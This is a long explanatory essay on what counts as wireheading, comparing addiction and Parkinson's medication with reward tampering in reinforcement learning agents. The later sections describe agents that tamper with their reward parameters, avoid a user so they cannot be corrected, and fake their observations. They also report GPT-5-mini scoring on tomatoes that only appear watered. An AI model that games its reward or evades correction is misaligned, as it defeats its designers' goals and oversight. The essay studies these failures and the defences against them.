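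One explanation is that the medication, by keeping dopamine receptors active, may prevent other neurons from detecting the dip in dopamine that normally follows a disappointing outcome. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues had patients learn by trial and error which symbols were usually correct. Patients were better at avoiding bad symbols than at choosing good ones when they were off medication, and the reverse was true when they were on it.

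A small calculation shows how this could lead to gambling. Suppose a bet wins 1 unit 40% of the time and loses 1 unit 60% of the time, for an average loss of 0.2. A learner that corrects its estimate equally after wins and losses will settle near −0.2 and stop betting. If the medication halves every negative error, the estimate V settles where the two kinds of correction balance:

0.4 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.6 × (1 + V)

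This gives a V of about 0.14, so the learner now values a losing bet as if it made money.

The patient and the doctor both wanted the pills to help the patient move more easily, and neither wanted this effect. Everitt and Hutter's definition allows for accidental wireheading, but it doesn't fit well here because it is about a distorted reward, and the patient sees every loss correctly but doesn't learn enough from it. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* would presumably count the agonists as wireheading whether or not the patient gambled.

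Requiring intent would exclude the patient, but it would also exclude the rat at the lever if intent means understanding one's effect on one's own reward system. A weaker requirement is that the agent keeps doing something because of its effect on the learning signal. The rat keeps pressing because of what the current does to its brain, and a cocaine user keeps taking cocaine for a similar reason. The patient doesn't meet this requirement, because the patient keeps taking the pills to relieve stiffness and tremor. The altered signal sustains the patient's gambling, but the pills caused the alteration.

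This requirement also separates patients who take the same medicine. A small number of Parkinson's patients come to take far more levodopa than prescribed, even when it causes violent involuntary movements, and resist dose reductions. If they do so for the drug's effect on their motivation or mood, they are wireheading in much the same sense as a cocaine user. A patient who follows the prescription is not wireheading, even if that patient develops a severe gambling problem.

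## By whose standard can a brain be said to wirehead?

If two Parkinson's patients take the same drug and only one is wireheading, they differ in what they want from the pills. Armstrong (2019) argues in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* that the same applies to machines. On this view, wireheading can be defined only relative to a goal and is not a natural category.

His example is an AI whose reward depends entirely on a button. The designers have invited a tester to press the button if the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like a clear case of wireheading. But suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers want the inspector to press the button and go away. Then the AI has done what its designers wanted. The software and its behaviour are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart by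 examining the AI.

Armstrong's title slightly overstates the conclusion. In each story there is a fact about what the designers wanted, and an observer can be wrong about it. Whether a system is wireheading therefore depends on a goal, not on who is looking. For a designed machine, the obvious goal is the designers'. A brain has no designer, so people substitute something else, usually without saying so: what evolution selected the brain's signals for, what the person wants on reflection, what the person's other desires are aimed at, or pleasure itself.

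One of Armstrong's commenters tried to avoid the choice by proposing that an agent wireheads when it gains direct access to its own reward function and sets it to the maximum, so that nothing in the outside world affects it any more. This definition seems to require only facts about causes, but Armstrong replied that it still assumes that maximum reward isn't what we want.

A dental anaesthetic shows why the assumption matters for brains. It blocks the pain signal that the drill would cause. This is a small version of the change the commenter described, except that it removes a punishment instead of adding a reward. People don't call this wireheading, because the patient wants the tooth repaired and the pain would not help with that.

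### What evolution selected for

Biologists talk about what hearts and eyes are for without supposing that anyone designed them. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) explains what such talk means. Roughly, a thing has the proper function of doing a certain job if it is a copy of earlier things that did that job, and it exists partly because they did. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped spread the genes that build hearts.

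On this account, a thing's function depends on its history, so a thing can have a function it cannot perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Any standard for wireheading must also allow for this kind of failure. If the function of a reward signal were whatever the signal now does, then responding to an electrode in a rat's brain would be part of the signal's function, and nothing would have gone wrong.

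On Millikan's account, something has gone wrong. Animals respond to sweetness as they do because the response led their ancestors to food. Electric current applied to the same system produces the response without leading the animal to food, which is the benefit that explains why the response exists. The rats that starved during their daily sessions with the lever are an extreme example.

By this standard, much of ordinary life also seems to count as wireheading. Tomasik (2014) reports a friend's remark that society is drifting towards wireheading, with junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control. All of them satisfy desires without helping anyone to survive or gain power. A couple who use contraception get the pleasure of sex without the reproduction that explains why sex is pleasant. If they are wireheading, the word no longer describes anything unusual.

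A defender of the evolutionary standard could reply that a signal can have a chain of functions. Sexual pleasure leads to sex, sex to conception, and conception to descendants. Perhaps a signal has been bypassed only when the first link fails. Contraception would then not count as a bypass, because the pleasure still comes from sex, while an electrode that produced the same pleasure without sex would. But this reply needs a way to identify the first link. For example, artificial sweetener bypasses the taste signal if the tongue's function is to detect sugar, but not if its function is to detect sweet things.

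Another reply draws on Millikan, who extends proper functions to learned behaviour, artefacts and even conscious intentions, whose functions match their contents. On her theory, a contraceptive pill and the couple's intention in using it both have the function of preventing conception. Sex still has the function it inherited from the couple's ancestors, but the theory doesn't make that older function more authoritative. Someone who calls the couple wireheads has therefore chosen one function over the other, and that choice needs its own defence.

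Functions acquired during a lifetime could cause more trouble. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses a proposal by Justin Garson and David Papineau that things can gain new functions by persisting when others don't, even if nothing copies them. Suppose this applies to brain connections, and some of a rat's connections survive because they led it to press the lever and get more current. Their function might then be to get current, in which case the habit that made the rat a textbook wirehead would be working properly.

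Defining function by history also produces odd results in the other direction. Millikan imagines scattered molecules forming an exact double of a person by chance. The double's heart has no proper function, because it is not a copy of anything. If the original person was addicted to heroin, the double would crave it just as badly, but no signal in its brain would have a function for the heroin to bypass. Millikan accepts such conclusions and compares the double to fool's gold.

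The willing addict imagined by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt is a harder test than any of these. He is delighted to be addicted to a drug and would do whatever he could to restore the addiction if it began to weaken. By the evolutionary standard he is wireheading, however happy he is, because the drug supplies the signal without food, company or anything else that the signal evolved to promote.

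In a patient with Parkinson's, the dying dopamine neurons still have the function of helping to control movement, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping, and the medicine does part of their work. If the patient starts to gamble, however, the same medicine may be restoring that function while blocking another, by hiding the dip in dopamine that should follow a loss.

Even clear evolutionary facts may not matter to the person concerned. Tomasik writes that spreading his genes is not the purpose of his life. He treats the "preferences" of genes as one level among several. A lower level could be the physical processes that produced the genes, such as the growth of entropy, and nobody thinks a person has failed by producing too little entropy.

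### What the person wants on reflection

Frankfurt introduced the willing addict in a 1971 essay about free will, along with two other addicts whose addictions are physically the same. He distinguishes a first-order desire, which is wanting to do something, from a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you.

The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. He always takes the drug despite struggling not to. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two desires but has no preference about which one he acts on. The willing addict acts on his desire for the drug and wants to do so.

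Suppose wireheading means bypassing what a person wants on reflection. Then Frankfurt's unwilling addict wireheads, but his willing addict does not. A wanton has no reflective wishes to bypass, and Frankfurt counts very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons. So this standard does not apply to a rat pressing a lever, the usual example of wireheading.

It does explain why people disagree about the willing addict. Another commenter on Armstrong's post argued that heroin users often know what they are doing and choose to feel good because that is what they want. To them it feels like getting what they want, and it looks like wireheading only to someone who judges by another goal, such as evolutionary fitness. Armstrong mostly agreed, but pointed out that addicts can prefer at various moments not to have the drug. He said he had done things, such as following the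 news, that he knew he didn't want to do before, during or after.

Armstrong's experience makes a stronger case than later regret does. Someone who enjoys a drug on Friday and regrets it on Saturday might just have changed their mind. But if a person never approves of what they are doing, it serves none of their considered wishes. Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and liking suggests how this could happen, since a cue can pull someone towards something they neither enjoy nor endorse.

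But the drug may also have changed the wishes. If the willing addict hated the idea of addiction before his first dose, it is unclear whether to judge him by his wishes then or now. Tomasik describes the same choice in artificial agents. An agent that considers rewriting its own reward code will refuse if it judges the change by its present goals, which it would stop pursuing, but will go ahead if it judges by the goals it will have afterwards.

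Judging people only by their earlier wishes would be too strict, since education and parenthood also change what people want. Frankfurt does not make the origin of the addict's wishes decisive. He allows that the willing addict could be fully responsible for taking the drug even if someone else had deliberately made him an addict. That may be right about responsibility, but it is awkward as a test for wireheading, because a drug that reliably made its users approve of it could never count as wireheading them.

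Reflective wishes can also be misguided. Lecture notes from Pomona College raise the question of whether someone might be freer acting on a desire they wish they didn't have. For example, a person brought up to think music is sinful may wish they didn't enjoy it. If reflective wishes set the standard, secretly going to a concert would be closer to wireheading for this person than taking heroin is for the willing addict.

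The Parkinson's patient wants to walk and approves of taking pills for it, so the medicine doesn't bypass anything. If the patient also gambles and hates it, the gambling resembles the unwilling addict's drug use. But nothing is wrong with the gambling by this standard if the patient is delighted with it, even if the medicine produced the delight.

### One part of a person against another

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that human and artificial wireheading differ in kind. A person who wireheads, he thinks, satisfies one part of their personality, usually one that values simple pleasure, at the expense of other parts that value things in the outside world. An AI that seizes its reward has no such division. It does exactly what its code specifies, and the result is a failure only relative to what its programmers intended.

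The attraction of this view for brains is that it requires neither evolution nor reflection, so it can apply even to a rat. Rossi and Stutz's starving rats were still hungry while choosing the current, so something in them that was directed at food had been overridden by something else that was not directed at food.

Nearly every choice frustrates some desire, which makes this view difficult to apply. Someone who gets up early to train for a race goes against the part of them that wants to sleep, and nobody says that the ambitious part has wireheaded. Distinguishing this from addiction requires deciding which part's desire should have taken priority. Yudkowsky's description suggests favouring desires about the outside world, but sleep is hardly a fake reward, and an ambition can ruin a life. The most likely bases for ranking the parts are evolution and the person's considered wishes, so this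 view tends to depend on one of those standards.

Tomasik draws a more radical conclusion from the same picture. He doubts that an organism has one true goal to discover, and prefers to weigh its many conflicting desires by how much he cares about each. The judgment then depends on the observer's values, so Armstrong's title fits better here than in the story of the inspector.

Frankfurt describes the willing addict as altogether delighted, so if no other part of him objects, he is not wireheading on this view. The patient's use of medicine to move more easily also involves no conflict. Compulsive gambling often would involve conflict, since the patient usually cares about other uses for the money.

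### Pleasure as the goal

The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* recounts the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's view that pleasure is the only good. On this view, someone who produces pleasure directly with a brain electrode has reached the goal by a shorter route and hasn't bypassed anything.

The philosopher David Pearce has defended a similar position by comparing bliss to pain. Damaged nerves can cause severe pain that doesn't signal an injury. Nobody thinks such pain is fake, or less bad because it carries no useful information. Pearce asks why bliss that carries no information should be less good.

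This is a strong argument about value, but it doesn't settle whether direct stimulation is wireheading. Pain from damaged nerves is real suffering and also a false alarm. Similarly, pleasure from an electrode could be a real benefit to the person and still be a signal that no longer tracks what it evolved to track. A hedonist can therefore say either that direct stimulation isn't wireheading or that it is wireheading and there is nothing wrong with it.

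Pearce proposes using genetics to raise people's normal level of happiness, rather than to keep them in constant bliss. Their feelings would still rise and fall with events, so it is hard to say what anyone would be bypassing.

By the hedonist standard, some electrode stimulation still counts as wireheading. Heath's patient with epilepsy kept choosing a button that irritated him, so he was missing the goal if the goal was pleasure. The clearest case would be a current or drug that increases "wanting" without liking. The willing addict would be wireheading only if he had stopped enjoying the drug. (A hedonist might still advise him to quit if he will lose more pleasure later than he gains now, but that is an objection to his planning.) The patient's medicine doesn't count as wireheading as long as it brings relief, but the gambling does unless it is enjoyable on balance.

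The best-known argument against making pleasure the only goal is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which he described in 1974 and revised in 1989. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once connected, you forget that you chose it. Nozick asked whether you would connect for the rest of your life. Most people say no, which is hard to explain if only experiences matter. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a survey in which 66 of 79 students preferred reality.

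Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been simulated, then asking whether they wanted to disconnect. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% wanted to return to reality when they were told nothing about their real lives. Only 13% did if they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50% if they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still takes such results as a sign that status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, may explain much of the reluctance to plug in.

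The prison result is weak evidence, since a person can value reality and still not want to live in a cell. The Monaco result is stronger evidence, but each version had only 24 participants, and leaving the machine also meant losing everyone they knew. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) tested how much other people matter to the choice. Of 140 Americans, 42% thought that connecting would be best for them. In a separate group of 101, who were told that their friends and family had all accepted machines of their own, 68% thought so. Much of the apparent attachment to reality may therefore be a wish to stay with particular people.

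The machine is also an imperfect model of wireheading, because it replaces what people perceive, whereas drugs and electrodes mostly change how people feel about what they perceive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven that tested something closer to wireheading. When they replaced the machine with a pill that improves how life feels without altering perception, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%.

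These surveys show that people disagree about how much they want besides pleasure, and that their answers shift with the wording, but they can't show whether pleasure is the only good. The disagreement matters most for the standard based on considered wishes, because direct stimulation would bypass some people's goals but not others'.

### Where the standards agree

The table shows whether each case bypasses the goal that each standard supplies.

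| Case | What evolution selected for | Considered wishes | Other parts of the agent | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict who no longer enjoys the drug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Willing addict who enjoys the drug | Yes | No | No, if no part objects | No |
| Rat that starves at the lever | Yes | Doesn't apply | Yes, hunger loses | Unknown |
| Parkinson's patient without compulsions | No | No | No | No |
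| Parkinson's patient who hates gambling but can't stop | Yes, in learning from losses | Yes, by the gambling | Yes | Probably |

The unwilling addict is wireheading by all four standards and the patient without compulsions by none, so people can use the word "wireheading" in those cases without saying which goal they mean. A bypassed goal is not enough to count as wireheading, though, because the patient who gambles still takes the pills in order to move.

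Leaving the standard unstated causes arguments about the willing addict. Two people could agree about every neuron in his brain and still disagree about whether he is wireheading, because one judges by evolution and the other by what the addict wants. The starving rat causes less argument, but only because most people judge it by the same standard. It has no considered wishes, and nobody knows how much it enjoys the current, so people who call it a wirehead are usually relying on what evolution selected its signals for.

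## How do causal diagrams define reward tampering when the reward is marked?

A machine's designer can state which variable is its reward and what that reward is for, which nobody can do for a rat. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues use this to define tampering precisely. They draw a causal diagram of the agent and its world and mark the variables that the agent optimises. Each marked variable is a designated reward node. The diagram then shows which other variables the agent might gain from changing.

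### Decisions, utilities and paths

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the method with a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is a decision node, a choice the agent makes. The person's fitness is a utility node, a quantity the agent tries to maximise. Everything else, such as how much the person exercises, is a chance node. An arrow from one node to another normally means the first directly affects the second, but an arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the first node's value when it decides. The program can't observe exercise, for example, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker.

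More exercise would make the person fitter, so the program would benefit from it. But no arrow leads from the recommendation to exercise, so the program has no way to bring it about. The 2019 definition of an incentive ignored this, and *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises it for including things an agent cannot feasibly achieve. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove a narrower rule. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable X only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility node:

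decision → … → X → … → utility

Suppose a program chooses which posts to show someone and gets utility from clicks. The posts change the person's opinions, and the opinions affect what the person clicks on. Opinions therefore lie on a causal path from the program's decision to its utility, and the program may gain by manipulating them. The designers could instead base utility on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the person's original opinions. Changing the person's opinions would then not increase the program's utility.

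The formal definition isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through X. Let U be the utility that follows from the agent's actual decision. Let U_(X_d) be the utility if X alone responded as though the agent had chosen d instead. The agent has an instrumental goal to control X if, however it goes about behaving optimally,

E[U_(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where E stands for the expected value. If no path runs through X, the two sides are equal whatever numbers the modeller puts into the diagram. If there is a path, they differ for some numbers and not for others. For instance, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward gains nothing by changing it, although the path is there.

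So a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal, but it can't prove that one exists or show how strong it is. Ruling one out also depends on drawing the right arrows. For example, if people who eat less also exercise less, the calorie diagram is missing an arrow, and the program may have a reason to influence exercise. An agent may also change a variable as a side effect, without having any goal concerning it.

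### An implemented reward and an intended one

To apply the diagrams to tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward function that the machine actually runs from the one its designers intended. At time t the two rewards are

implemented reward = R(S_t; Θ_t)
intended reward = R(S_t; Θ*)

where S_t is the state of the world. The parameters Θ_t say how much the implemented function pays for what, and they can change. The intended parameters Θ* stay fixed. The designers also rely on the agent to behave in certain ways, so that the implemented function will lead it to do the intended task. Everitt and colleagues call these the intended-RF conditions, with RF short for reward function. An agent tampers with its reward function when it influences the function by breaking these conditions.

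Their example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step the reward is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the implemented function initially rewards rocks instead. Two squares on the grid hold the parameters, and each parameter flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its square. Another square represents the user, who sets both parameters to their intended values when the agent passes. The intended-RF conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user or step on the parameter squares.

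A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises whatever reward it will receive, so it sets both parameters to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. The diagram has a path that makes this possible, from the agent's action to the parameters to the reward. The designers wanted the agent to use the path from its action to the position of the diamonds to the reward instead.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

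Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a remedy while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent should evaluate every possible future with its current reward function. At time k, it would maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future times t, instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). The extra reward that a changed function would give then doesn't count in favour of changing it.

Such an agent can undo its own work. If its reward function changes from favouring rocks to favouring diamonds, it may push rocks into the goal area in the morning and push them out in the afternoon. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to deal with this time inconsistency (TI).

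A TI-considering agent predicts that its later self will follow the reward function it has then, and plans accordingly. In the grid, the agent currently values rocks and foresees that visiting the user would make it collect diamonds, so it avoids the user and the parameter squares and collects rocks. The relevant causal path runs from the present action to the future parameters, then to the future action, the state of the world and the reward, calculated with the current reward function.

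A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions. In the diagram of its planning, no path leads through the reward function's future parameters to its reward, so it has no reason to protect or alter them. It doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function and the agent then collects diamonds.

The outcomes are easy to compare if the grid contains just one rock and one diamond:

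| Agent | What it puts in the goal area | Implemented reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The rock and the diamond | 2 | 0 |
| TI-considering | The rock | 1 | −1 |
| TI-ignoring | The diamond | 1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent does worst by the designers' standard, although it never alters its reward function. It walks around the user to prevent them from correcting it, which violates the intended-RF conditions. If the implemented function had been right from the start, this caution would have been useful, because it would also have protected the function from accidental changes.

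For both agents, these results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also be state-based, meaning that it rewards states of the world and not the agent's having a particular reward function. The TI-considering result also assumes that the parameters carry no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might alter its reward function just to learn from the user's reaction.

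### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also feed false information to its reward function without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and the reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Visiting a special square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The plan that earns the most reward is to add four fakes and then go look at the goal area.

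Everitt and colleagues write the observation as O(S_t; Θ^O_t), where the parameters Θ^O determine how it depends on task-relevant features of the world. An agent tampers with the input if it changes this dependence beyond its intended range of variation. For example, taping pictures to the camera lens is tampering, but turning the camera isn't. An agent that navigates by the same observations the reward function uses has some reason to keep them accurate, but this reason no longer applies if the reward function has its own camera.

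Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on a similar problem, a garden where one square makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini's average observed reward was 13.26, but its average was only 3.41 when just the tomatoes that were really watered counted. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures. The prompts didn't state the task, so GPT-5-mini's gap doesn't show that it planned to falsify its inputs or knew it was deceiving anyone.

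Judging the future by the current reward function doesn't solve this problem, because that function also rewards fake diamonds. Bill Hibbard proposed basing reward on the agent's beliefs instead, which also stops a cleaning robot from closing its eyes. This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is really going.

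### A learner that screens its own experience

Schmidhuber's remedy had little practical testing in standard reinforcement learning until *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduced a learner built around it. The learner treats each new experience as a possible change to its values and decides whether to learn from it.

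Their version of rocks and diamonds starts with the right rewards, +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock at every step. A switch raises the observed reward for rocks to +10, though the designers still want only diamonds. The program first trains in a safe copy of the grid without the switch, where it learns a model of the reward and a value function. It then moves to the full grid. When it receives a reward that differs noticeably from the one it predicted, it makes two copies of itself and trains one with the new experience and one without. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with the same frozen estimator:

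score = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ

Here the r̂ terms are the rewards the program's current model predicts over n steps, and Q is its current estimate of the value of what comes after. The program keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other copy. A copy that has learned about the +10 pushes rocks. The current model still rates pushing rocks as bad, so the program discards the experience.

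Opryshko and colleagues tried the method on four grids and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. In the grid tests, each copy trained for 5,000 steps, and the program scored it over 20 simulated runs of 30 steps. In one robot task, a hidden button gave an arm 50 points for staying in one spot. The ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. The screening learner did about as well on the intended task as a learner that received the true reward.

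Much of the protection seems to come from the early training. Opryshko and colleagues also tested a learner with no screening that kept using the reward model from its early training. It matched the learner with the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But in a grid with a shortcut that loses points only when a supervisor is present, nine of its ten runs did worse than the worst run with the true reward. In a box-moving task, 300 steps of safe training were enough for the screening learner to avoid the false reward in every run. Without safe training, it did no better than an ordinary learner.

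The method also guarantees that the program will reject any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, as long as the estimator is never wrong by more than ε about how well a copy would do at the intended task. This condition is demanding, and a learned estimator is not guaranteed to meet it. In the tomato garden, the method worked only when the program could simulate the true state of the tomatoes instead of their appearance. Screening also made training on the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

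Like the TI-considering agent, this learner protects the values it already has, including mistaken ones. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial estimator could entrench bad preferences, and that the method would not stop the boat in CoastRunners from circling if its reward model had already learned to value the targets. The program doesn't need anyone to label the switch as part of its reward function, but someone must supply experience free of false rewards, which requires judging which rewards are false.

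### Electrodes, drugs and sweetener

Everitt and colleagues class drugs taken for pleasure and the rats' electrodes as tampering with the reward function, and virtual reality as tampering with its inputs. The idea is that a headset shows the brain false scenes but leaves its way of responding to them intact, while an electrode or drug acts on the response itself.

Using artificial sweetener, which Malmesbury (2024) calls "fake fuel" in *There is way too much serendipity*, is gaming by Everitt and colleagues' definitions, though it may seem to belong with virtual reality. Drinking a diet soda doesn't change how the tongue works, and sugar will taste just as sweet tomorrow. The drinker's reward function is intact but assigns too much reward to the soda. The miracle berry is a better example of input tampering because it changes how the tongue responds, making sour food taste sweet for a while.

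The case is less clear if the person stirs the sweetener into their own coffee. This resembles putting a picture in front of a camera, which Everitt and colleagues count as input tampering even though the camera still correctly shows what is in front of it. To decide whether the sweetener is gaming or tampering, we would have to know how much the relation between sweetness and energy was meant to vary. A camera's designer can specify this for the camera, but nobody specified it for the tongue. The choice may matter little, since Everitt and colleagues regard input tampering as a special kind of gaming.

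The reward from taste evidently isn't based on beliefs. If it were, a person who had read the label would get no reward from the sweetness, and the problem would disappear. Tomasik suggests a continuum on which the neural network that makes sugar taste good is a very simple model of the world, too simple to distinguish sugar from a convincing substitute.

Repeated use might also change the reward function itself. Scientific American's *Tricking Taste Buds but Not the Brain* describes a study in which Green and Murphy scanned the brains of 24 people as they sipped water sweetened with sugar or saccharin. With both sweeteners, regular drinkers of diet soda showed more activity in several reward regions than people who didn't drink it. But people whose brains already responded strongly to sweetness may be the ones who choose diet soda. If the drinks caused the difference, a habit that began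 with a misleading input also changed the reward function.

In software, an engineer can usually tell a changed function from a changed input. They can record the input as a string of bits, run the function on it again and check whether the output is the same. A brain has no single place where an engineer could record the complete input to its reward function, and the test may change the brain, because the brain learns from what happens.

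Many of the most effective stimulation electrodes were in a tract of fibres that carries signals between brain regions. The current gives the reward function a false input if the function begins where those fibres end, but overrides part of the function if it includes them. Rats that received a replay of their own stimulation still worked for food and water as usual, so the current had not obviously changed how they valued either. This fits a false input at least as well as a changed function. Cocaine is closer to a changed function, because the same burst of dopamine has a larger effect while the drug is active.

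Hunger neurons are also hard to classify as either an input to the reward function or a parameter of it. Their firing looks like an input because it signals that the body needs energy, but it also makes food more rewarding, as a parameter would. A mouse that presses a lever to activate these neurons changes both the input and the parameter at once.

The definition handles Parkinson's medication better, because Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering, correction and accidents by what started the change. A doctor who prescribes the medicine is correcting a fault, and any gambling that results is an accident. A patient who secretly takes more for its effect on their mood is tampering.

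The remedies transfer poorly to people because the assumptions behind the remedies often fail. A person's reward function isn't private if others can see from their face what they enjoy. It isn't state-based either if the person cares about which desires they have. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, wants to be rid of the craving itself, not only its consequences. Everitt and colleagues assume clearly defined channels for action and observation, and they leave to future work the question of goals that arise from intrinsic objectives.

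### The same world without labels

The most important limitation applies to machines as well as brains. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, doesn't mark any part of the world as the reward function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't be used to tell whether an agent has tampered with its reward.

The rocks-and-diamonds grid shows reward tampering because Everitt and colleagues interpreted two of its squares as the agent's reward function and said how the agent was supposed to treat them. The same grid could be presented as a puzzle game in which those squares are switches that set each object's point value and the user is a trap that resets them. A player who sets both values to +1 and collects everything has found the best solution. The moves and rewards are the same as before, but nobody would call this tampering.

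Drawing a utility node is already an interpretation. In a footnote, the 2019 paper on agent incentives borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An ordinary causal graph can represent a physical stance, which explains a system by its physical causes, while an influence diagram can represent an intentional stance, which explains it by its goals. Two scientists could therefore agree on every connection in a mouse's brain and draw different influence diagrams. If one marks the hunger neurons as part of the reward function, a mouse that presses a lever to activate them may be tampering. If the other treats their firing as part of the state of the world and marks a reward further downstream, the mouse is only changing the world in a way it finds rewarding. Which scientist is right can't be settled from the diagrams and would have to be tested in experiments on the mouse.

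## Can experiments find the reward in a system where nobody marked it?

Nothing in a mouse's brain is labelled as the reward, but an experimenter can change what the mouse's actions lead to and see whether its behaviour changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a procedure for identifying which variables in a causal diagram are decisions and which are utilities. If the procedure worked on brains, two scientists who had drawn different diagrams of the same mouse could use it to find out which diagram was right.

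The procedure relies on defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would set them differently if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe, so the rock isn't an agent.

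Whether something is an agent can depend on whether we include the process that produced it. If an engineer converts a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat will carry on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. The same reasoning could apply to a rat. Its taste for sweetness might barely change if sweet food stopped supplying energy, but natural selection would probably change it over many generations. Someone who experimented on one rat might therefore find a different utility than someone who could study its whole lineage.

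### The mouse and the cheese

The main example in *Discovering Agents* has three squares in a row. A mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3.

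Three ordinary variables describe a single trial: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. For each one, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's rule for choosing, the mechanism for position is the probability of slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right.

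Pushing the mouse into the left square once changes its position but no mechanism. To change a mechanism, the experimenter has to alter the ice, or where the cheese usually is, for many trials so that the mouse has time to learn.

The procedure tests the variables in pairs by varying one, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the other responds. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse learns to choose left. If the cheese is usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four, it also learns to choose left, because that usually takes it to the right. So the mouse's rule responds to both the cheese's location and the ice.

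These responses don't yet separate what the mouse wants from its means of getting it. To separate them, the experimenter cuts off a variable's effects and repeats the test. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects how often it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram to cut off, and the mouse still responds to changes in the cheese's location. The procedure therefore marks getting the cheese as a utility and the choice as a decision. The experimenter also checks that the mouse stops responding once its choice affects nothing, since otherwise the mouse's rule might be changing for some unrelated reason.

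### An actor and a critic

One of the paper's applications resembles a brain more closely. Many learning programs contain a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which uses those predictions to choose an action. Suppose going left brings a reward of 1 and going right brings nothing. If an experimenter swaps the rewards, the critic learns new predictions and the actor starts going right. But if the experimenter freezes the critic's predictions before the swap, the actor keeps going left.

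The procedure finds two agents here. The actor's utility is the critic's rating of the action it takes, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that rating:

−(reward − rating)²

If the modeller treats the actor and critic as separate agents, neither has the reward itself as its utility. If the modeller leaves out the ratings and treats the two as one system, the procedure finds a single agent whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate, at different levels of detail. They add that a modeller who drew only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

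The diagram's level of detail affects whether a system appears to be wireheading. If an electrode raises the rating of one action, the detailed diagram shows the actor getting more of what it optimises by taking that action. In the coarser diagram, which leaves out the ratings, the same system seems to have started making bad choices.

Another application casts doubt on a design that had seemed safe, in which a program chooses posts to maximise the clicks that a separate model predicts from a person's original opinions. If the designers trained that model on past users, a change in how posts affect people's opinions would change the model's predictions, and therefore the program's recommendations. The program would then adapt to its own influence on people, although the original diagram shows no path for it to gain from that influence. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams are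 reliable only when no mechanism except a decision rule responds to other mechanisms.

### What the procedure assumes

The procedure provably recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

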